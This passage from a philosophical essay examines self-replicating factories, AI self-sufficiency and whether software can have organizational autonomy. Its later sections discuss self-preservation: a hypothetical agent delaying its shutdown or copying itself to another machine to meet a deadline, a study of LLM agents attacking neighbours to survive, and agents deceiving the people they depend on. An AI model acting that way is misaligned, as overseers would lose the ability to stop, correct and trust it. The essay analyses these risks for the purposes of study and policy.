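1. It picks up a part and checks whether it is the one the tape calls for.
2. If not, it throws the part back and tries another.
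3. It joins the right parts together until it has built a second machine like itself, with a blank tape.
4. It copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the new machine on.

Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine copies the tape that holds its description, so the description doesn't have to describe the tape. This avoids the old objection that a machine needing a complete description of itself would seem to need a description of that description, and so on forever.

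But the sea supplies complicated parts ready-made, and self-reproduction or self-repair is less impressive the more its surroundings provide. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) gives the extreme example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is complete except for the fuse. A robot that keeps a data centre running by replacing failed boards with new ones from a stockroom is closer to the fuse robot than to a cell.

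### A factory on the Moon

Participants in a 1980 NASA summer study, whose report Freitas and Gilbreath edited, tried to design a factory that would not need a supply of ready-made parts. It would land on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed", unpack itself over a year and then produce its own mass in machinery every year. It would spread over a disk 120 metres wide and use about 1.7 megawatts. Robots would dig up soil and melt some of it into basalt slabs for the floor. Under a roof of solar cells, other equipment would extract chemical elements, make parts and assemble them.

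The study divided closure, in the engineering sense of making everything the factory needs, into three kinds:

- *Matter closure:* the factory can make all its own materials and parts.
- *Energy closure:* it can supply enough power in the right form.
- *Information closure:* it can control the whole process.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space, which didn't involve factories that copied themselves, had estimated that factories could supply 90% to 96% of their own materials. Engineers call the imported remainder "vitamin parts". The lunar team aimed for 100%. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains that this goal covered materials, parts and energy but not necessarily information, so people on Earth could have operated the factory by remote control.

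The last few per cent are the hardest. For each element, the study calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory would have to process to make a kilogram of machinery:

soil needed = share of the element in the machinery ÷ (share in the soil × fraction recovered)

The study assumed that the factory could recover 93% of each element. Lunar soil is about 6.8% aluminium, so a kilogram of machinery containing 100 grams of aluminium requires 0.1 ÷ (0.068 × 0.93) ≈ 1.6 kilograms of soil. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million of the soil, so one gram of copper requires 0.001 ÷ (0.0000144 × 0.93) ≈ 75 kilograms.

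The element that is hardest to obtain determines how much soil the whole factory needs. With the mix of 84 elements that American industry used, each kilogram of machinery would take 2,984 kilograms of soil. The team reduced this to 45 kilograms by designing a factory that needed only 18 elements. In both cases, 14 kilograms of soil or less would have provided over 90% of the machinery's mass.

Percentages of mass can be misleading, though. If the factory in the copper example processed only 10 kilograms of soil, it would have 99.9% of the mass it needed but only about an eighth of the copper, and might be unable to wire its motors. Microchips are a worse case, because making a few ounces of them takes tons of equipment. Freitas and Merkle quote an engineer who put microchips at the top of "everyone's list of 'vitamin parts'". The lunar design included a chip plant with an estimated mass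 of 7 tons.

Maintaining a factory takes less output than copying it. If the parts lasted ten years on average, the lunar factory could maintain itself by making 10 tons a year instead of 100. But it would still have to be able to make every kind of part.

The team concluded that full closure was possible in principle but called its figures crude estimates. Nobody has built such a factory. Later proposals are more gradual. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* proposes landing as little as 12 tons of equipment over about 20 years, starting with remote-controlled machines that couldn't fully copy themselves. In *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods*, Ellery (2020) works on 3D printing electric motors from basic materials and regards this as the key to a self-replicating lunar machine.

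### When could AI do without people?

An AI system could provide the information closure that the NASA team left open. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with their chips, robots and industry, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Just to keep running, it would have to repair and eventually replace its power stations, buildings and chips. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch new chips. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

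Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen. They disagree mainly about three things:

- **Robots.** Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their "brains", which AI progress could fix. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, because their hands are clumsy and a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week isn't worth having.
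- **Unwritten knowledge.** Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, or that AI will be able to work things out by trial and error.
- **The last 1%.** Lee expects machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, in mines, crawl spaces and up telephone poles all over the world. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these tasks too.

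Progress in software supports Cotra's views on robots' brains and unwritten knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about hardware such as elbow motors. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can produce anything at all in a sector without people. No major sector of the economy has reached it. She thinks AI research is very close, but expects the production of AI hardware to take longer. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* similarly distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. AI could improve its own software very quickly without making any chips.

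Cotra's test is also stricter than closure. Humanity would soon starve if every plant died, but human bodies still have closure. An AI system could likewise maintain itself while still trading with people. If autonomy requires a system to maintain its own physical parts, living things give a rough idea of how much maintenance it would have to do.

| What the AI system makes | What others supply | Closest living comparison |
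|---|---|---|
| Nothing, though it installs spare parts | All parts and electricity | None; it resembles the fuse robot |
| Its robots, racks and cables | Chips and electricity | A mitochondrion, which makes a few of its own proteins |
| All its parts, including chips and the equipment for making them | Refined materials and electricity | *Chlamydia*, which builds its own proteins with the host's energy and materials |
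| All its parts, plus its own mines and power stations | Ore and sunlight | A free-living bacterium |

*Chlamydia* is a reasonable minimum standard for autonomy, since it takes ATP from its host cell but makes the proteins that import and use it. By that standard, an AI system wouldn't have to own a power station, but it would have to make its own chips and the transformers and voltage regulators that control its electricity supply. Buying chips would be a greater dependence than an organism's need for vitamin B12, because chips control most of what the rest of the system does.

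### Would this be metabolism?

The lunar factory comes surprisingly close to metabolism in Boden's strong sense, which includes budgeting energy and building a body. Its roof collects energy, and electricity powers many different processes, as ATP does in cells. The chemical plant turns soil into new materials, the robots use them to replace worn parts, and the slag goes back into the pit as landfill. The lack of biochemistry is no better a reason to exclude the factory than it was to exclude the robot colony.

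Remote control would be a better reason to deny that the factory metabolizes. Freitas and Merkle count a factory as self-replicating if it makes all its own structure, even if people operate it. Boden couldn't count a factory operated by people as metabolizing, because the people would be budgeting its energy. That objection wouldn't apply if an AI system on the Moon ran the factory instead.

Theorists who require unstable parts could still object that the factory's steel and basalt would last for years without upkeep, whereas a cell's proteins would not. But the factory would also decay, only more slowly, because motors wear out and radiation damages chips and solar cells. Without repairs, it would eventually stop and be unable to restart itself.

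The metabolism would belong to the factory, and the AI would be one part of that factory. An identical copy of the AI could run on a rented server on Earth and give the same answers without maintaining any of its own hardware or energy supply.

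## What would follow for an AI system's goals, interests and oversight?

An AI system that ran its own lunar factory might seem to have a stake in keeping the factory going, while its copy on a rented server would not. Theorists of biological autonomy think differences like this explain where a system's goals come from.

### Whose goals are they?

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), argue that a system's norms are its own when they come from the conditions of its continued existence. In simple cases they use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

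1. A norm is something that a system can fail to meet. Planets can't fail to obey gravity, so gravity isn't a norm for them.
2. A norm isn't the system's own if it exists only because an observer or designer judges the system by it.
3. A precarious, self-maintaining system falls apart unless certain conditions hold, whatever anyone thinks of it.
4. These conditions therefore set a standard that belongs to the system, and the system is an agent if it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings to meet that standard.

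On this view, a Parkinson's tremor isn't an action, because although it starts in the person's body, it serves no norm of the person's. A kitten being warmed by its mother isn't acting either, because the mother provides the warmth, even though warmth is good for the kitten by its own norm. Barandiaran and colleagues also don't count a system as a model of agency if it only optimizes a function that someone else fixed, as AI models do in training.

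Suppose the programmer of the two memory routines schedules another process to erase them both at midnight. The erasure goes as the programmer intended, but it ends the loop. If software can have closure, the erasure is a failure by the routines' own standard. If closure must be physical, nothing has gone wrong, because only the programmer's standard applies.

Even if the routines have a norm, they hardly have a goal, because they keep reading memory in the same way whatever happens. A more capable program might actively protect itself, but its self-maintenance wouldn't explain why it also tried to prove theorems or sell books. Its training and instructions would explain that, as they do for programs without closure. So self-maintenance isn't enough to explain most of the goals people care about in AI.

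Organizational autonomy doesn't seem necessary for having goals. Tomczyk (2024) points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that writing a book, watching a film and voting are hard to explain as ways of keeping a body alive. A hunger striker even harms the body in pursuit of a goal. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that people maintain more than their survival. They allow norms to come from maintaining habits or coherent behaviour, so a hunger striker might be preserving a political identity.

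This reply is a problem for anyone who thinks closure must be physical. A habit doesn't build the brain it depends on, so if maintaining a habit can ground a norm, maintaining a pattern in a computer might too. The reply also risks becoming empty, because if a dying woman who plants an orchard for her neighbours is really maintaining her identity as a generous person, it is hard to think of a goal that wouldn't count as self-maintenance. The organizational view describes one way a standard can belong to a system, but doesn't show that it is the only way.

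### Autonomous but not alive

Boden was willing to call some robots autonomous without calling them alive, though she meant autonomy in behaviour. Tomczyk defends a similar separation between life and autonomous agency, in the sense used by Barandiaran and colleagues. Their three conditions for agency are individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry, with no explicit reference to life. Barandiaran later used the same conditions to assess language models.

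Tomczyk applies the conditions to two kinds of system that aren't alive as wholes. One is a person together with a device they use so closely that each continually affects the other. The other is a group that creates and enforces its own norms, as people in a queue do. She concludes that both can be autonomous agents, so agency doesn't require life. She leaves wholly artificial systems to be discussed separately, but suggests that an autonomous one would function like an organism without being biologically alive.

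The examples give only limited support to that suggestion. Tomczyk acknowledges that the living people in these systems enable them to meet the conditions. Her examples show that an agent can include more than an organism, but they don't show that an agent can exist without one.

She also discusses John Mingers's objection that groups don't produce their members. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had avoided this problem by treating messages, rather than people, as the parts of a social system, with each message leading to others. Mingers replies that Luhmann doesn't explain how messages produce anything without people to send them. A critic of software autonomy makes the same complaint about programs, which can't do anything without a processor.

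*Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* concludes that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own, and that any agency they appear to have belongs to the people who made them. One reason it gives is that every organism comes from an earlier one. But the first cells can't have come from earlier cells, so either they weren't agents or ancestry isn't essential to agency. Having a maker doesn't rule out agency either, because parents make children. The paper also gives a better reason, which is that an AI system can't generate its own hardware. That would exclude present systems but not a colony of robots that built its own chips.

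*A Matter of Time* proposes a general theory of agency that separates four conditions:

- *Autonomy:* the system regenerates the constraints it depends on while taking in matter and energy.
- *Goal-directedness:* its activity tends to keep it viable.
- *Agency:* it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in advance, using a capacity for anticipation that it produces and maintains itself.
- *Open-endedness:* it can change what it is able to sense, do and treat as relevant.

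These conditions aren't successive levels, and a system can be autonomous without being an agent. The theory is "substrate-neutral but organizationally demanding", so it doesn't require biochemistry. A language model alone doesn't meet the conditions because it doesn't maintain its hardware, energy supply or sensors. It could become part of a larger system that physically regenerated what it needed, but then the whole system would be the agent. Because the theory still requires physical upkeep, it is close to the material claim.

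An artificial agent would not have to be alive to have organizational autonomy. It would need something like a self-building factory if this autonomy must be physically realized, but if software can have closure, a program might qualify without one.

### Can anything be good or bad for a program?

Drought is bad for a wild plant whether or not anyone wants the plant, but oil is good for a car engine only because someone wants the engine to run. On the organizational view, this is because the plant maintains itself and the engine doesn't. If closure must be physical, a memory error in today's software is like rust in an engine, and is bad only for the software's users. If software can have closure, the error could be bad for the program itself, as drought is for the plant.

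Interests of this kind don't require awareness. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* quotes the philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who held that life involves "even an unconscious position of value". The paper lists both sentience and precariousness as characteristics of organisms but doesn't argue that one leads to the other. That inference would need another premise, such as the enactive view of experience. A lack of self-maintenance also wouldn't show that software feels nothing, since experience might depend on how a system processes information rather than on whether it repairs itself.

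Such minimal interests also probably do not matter morally. If an engineer ran a million copies of the two memory routines, few people would think switching off the computer was a catastrophe. Most would want to know whether anything in the computer could suffer.

### Staying on as a means to an end

A system can act to preserve itself without closure. Suppose an AI agent has to finish a report by Friday and learns that an engineer will shut down its server on Wednesday. If its only goal is to finish the report on time, it can improve its chances by delaying the shutdown or copying itself to another machine. Researchers call this instrumental convergence because systems with very different goals have the same reason to keep running.

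Closure doesn't imply resistance to shutdown. The two memory routines maintain each other, but neither would prevent someone from turning the system off.

One way to tell the cases apart would be to offer to replace the agent with a system that would do the task equally well. An agent that stays on only to do the task would have no reason to refuse. A refusal would suggest some other cause, though it could be a habit of imitating human writing rather than self-maintenance.

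In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested how language models behave when they can die in a simulation. Their agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid. They used two units of energy to move and one to stay put, gained 50 when they found food, and died when their energy ran out. Agents could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The basic prompt described these rules without giving the agents a goal.

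In the scarcity test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food on the grid. A second version added one sentence describing the model as a player in a simulation game. In another test, an agent had instructions to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. The route was either safe or blocked by poison. According to the prompt, the poison would soon kill any agent that stepped on it.

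| Model | Attacked, basic prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Obeyed, safe route | Obeyed, poisoned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
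| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83.3% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku, far from attacking, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials with the basic prompt.

The percentages and their reported spread fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably attacked five times out of six with the basic prompt and one time out of six with the "game" prompt. If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

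Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have genuine survival instincts, probably absorbed from human writing. They read GPT-4o's drop in attacks under the "game" prompt as a sign that its earlier attacks were more than strategic play. But the drop fits just as well with a model that continues whatever kind of story the prompt suggests. The basic prompt mentioned dying and killing, and the agents had to describe their "thoughts and feelings" at each step. Milder wording than "attack and kill" gave similar results in preliminary tests, but the agents still faced death in the story.

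The treasure test doesn't clearly set survival against the task, because a dead agent can't collect treasure. GPT-4.1 always obeyed, but its average progress north was 14 on the safe route and 6.7 on the poisoned one. This suggests that the poison usually killed it on the way. An agent that held back may have reasoned that going ahead was pointless.

None of these agents had closure. The simulation deducted their energy and removed those that died, but the models and computers running them did not change. The result still matters because a model that acts out self-preservation in a story might do the same with real tools.

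### Control or mutual dependence?

In *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, Revell (2026) describes Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft that the company intends to guide its models from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft puts human control above finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

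If the agent with the Friday deadline follows the rule about failing, it treats missing the deadline as better than evading the engineer, so it has no reason to evade her. The rules concern behaviour, so they apply equally to systems with and without closure. A self-maintaining program that accepted shutdown would be acting against one of its own norms, but hunger strikers do that too, so it isn't impossible. Whether training can make models follow the rules reliably is a separate, practical question.

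Masumori and colleagues propose treating alignment, the effort to make AI act as people want, as "compatibility among persistence conditions" instead of obedience. Their OpenLife agents depended on a budget, online platforms, human oversight and recognition from other agents, so harming those around them could have threatened their own survival. The researchers haven't seen the agents seize resources or try to escape containment, but they say this doesn't guarantee safety. People monitored the agents and could halt any of them, so the deployment didn't test whether such dependence would keep agents safe without human control.

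Dependence doesn't guarantee good behaviour in nature; *Chlamydia*, for example, harms the cells it depends on. An agent might also find it easier to deceive the people it depends on than to cooperate with them, or look for ways to need them less.

Whether closure must be physical affects how much control people would have over an autonomous AI system. If software can have closure, a program could maintain itself while people still owned its chips and power supply and could switch it off. If closure must be physical, an autonomous AI system would have to make its own chips, so it would already be free of one of the main forms of dependence that the proposal relies on. It might still need people for ore or electricity, but they would have less to bargain with.

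### Which decisions depend on the answer?

Most decisions about safety don't depend on whether autonomy must be physically realized. Engineers can test whether a model evades shutdown without deciding whether it is autonomous. A program that keeps restoring itself from copies on thousands of computers is hard to remove even if it lacks organizational closure. Whether an AI system could keep running without people depends on what it can build and repair, and both sides can agree on those facts while disagreeing about whether to call the system autonomous.

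Legal responsibility doesn't depend on closure either. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* attributes any harm that AI does entirely to human agency. But people can be held responsible even if machines are agents. A dog maintains itself and has its own goals, yet its owner may still have to pay if it bites someone.

Whether organizational autonomy must be physically realized matters to someone who wants to build an artificial agent with norms of its own. On the material claim, she would have to give the agent physical parts to make and repair, while on the functionalist view she could try to build it in a computer's memory.

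The question could also matter to a laboratory deciding whether to delete a self-maintaining program. If only physical self-maintenance counts, deletion can't be bad for the program in the organizational sense. If software can have organizational closure, deletion might be bad for it, and the laboratory would then have to ask whether the program feels anything. Someone who thinks feeling requires self-maintenance could rule it out only if self-maintenance must be physical, while someone who thinks feeling depends on something else would have to investigate either way.
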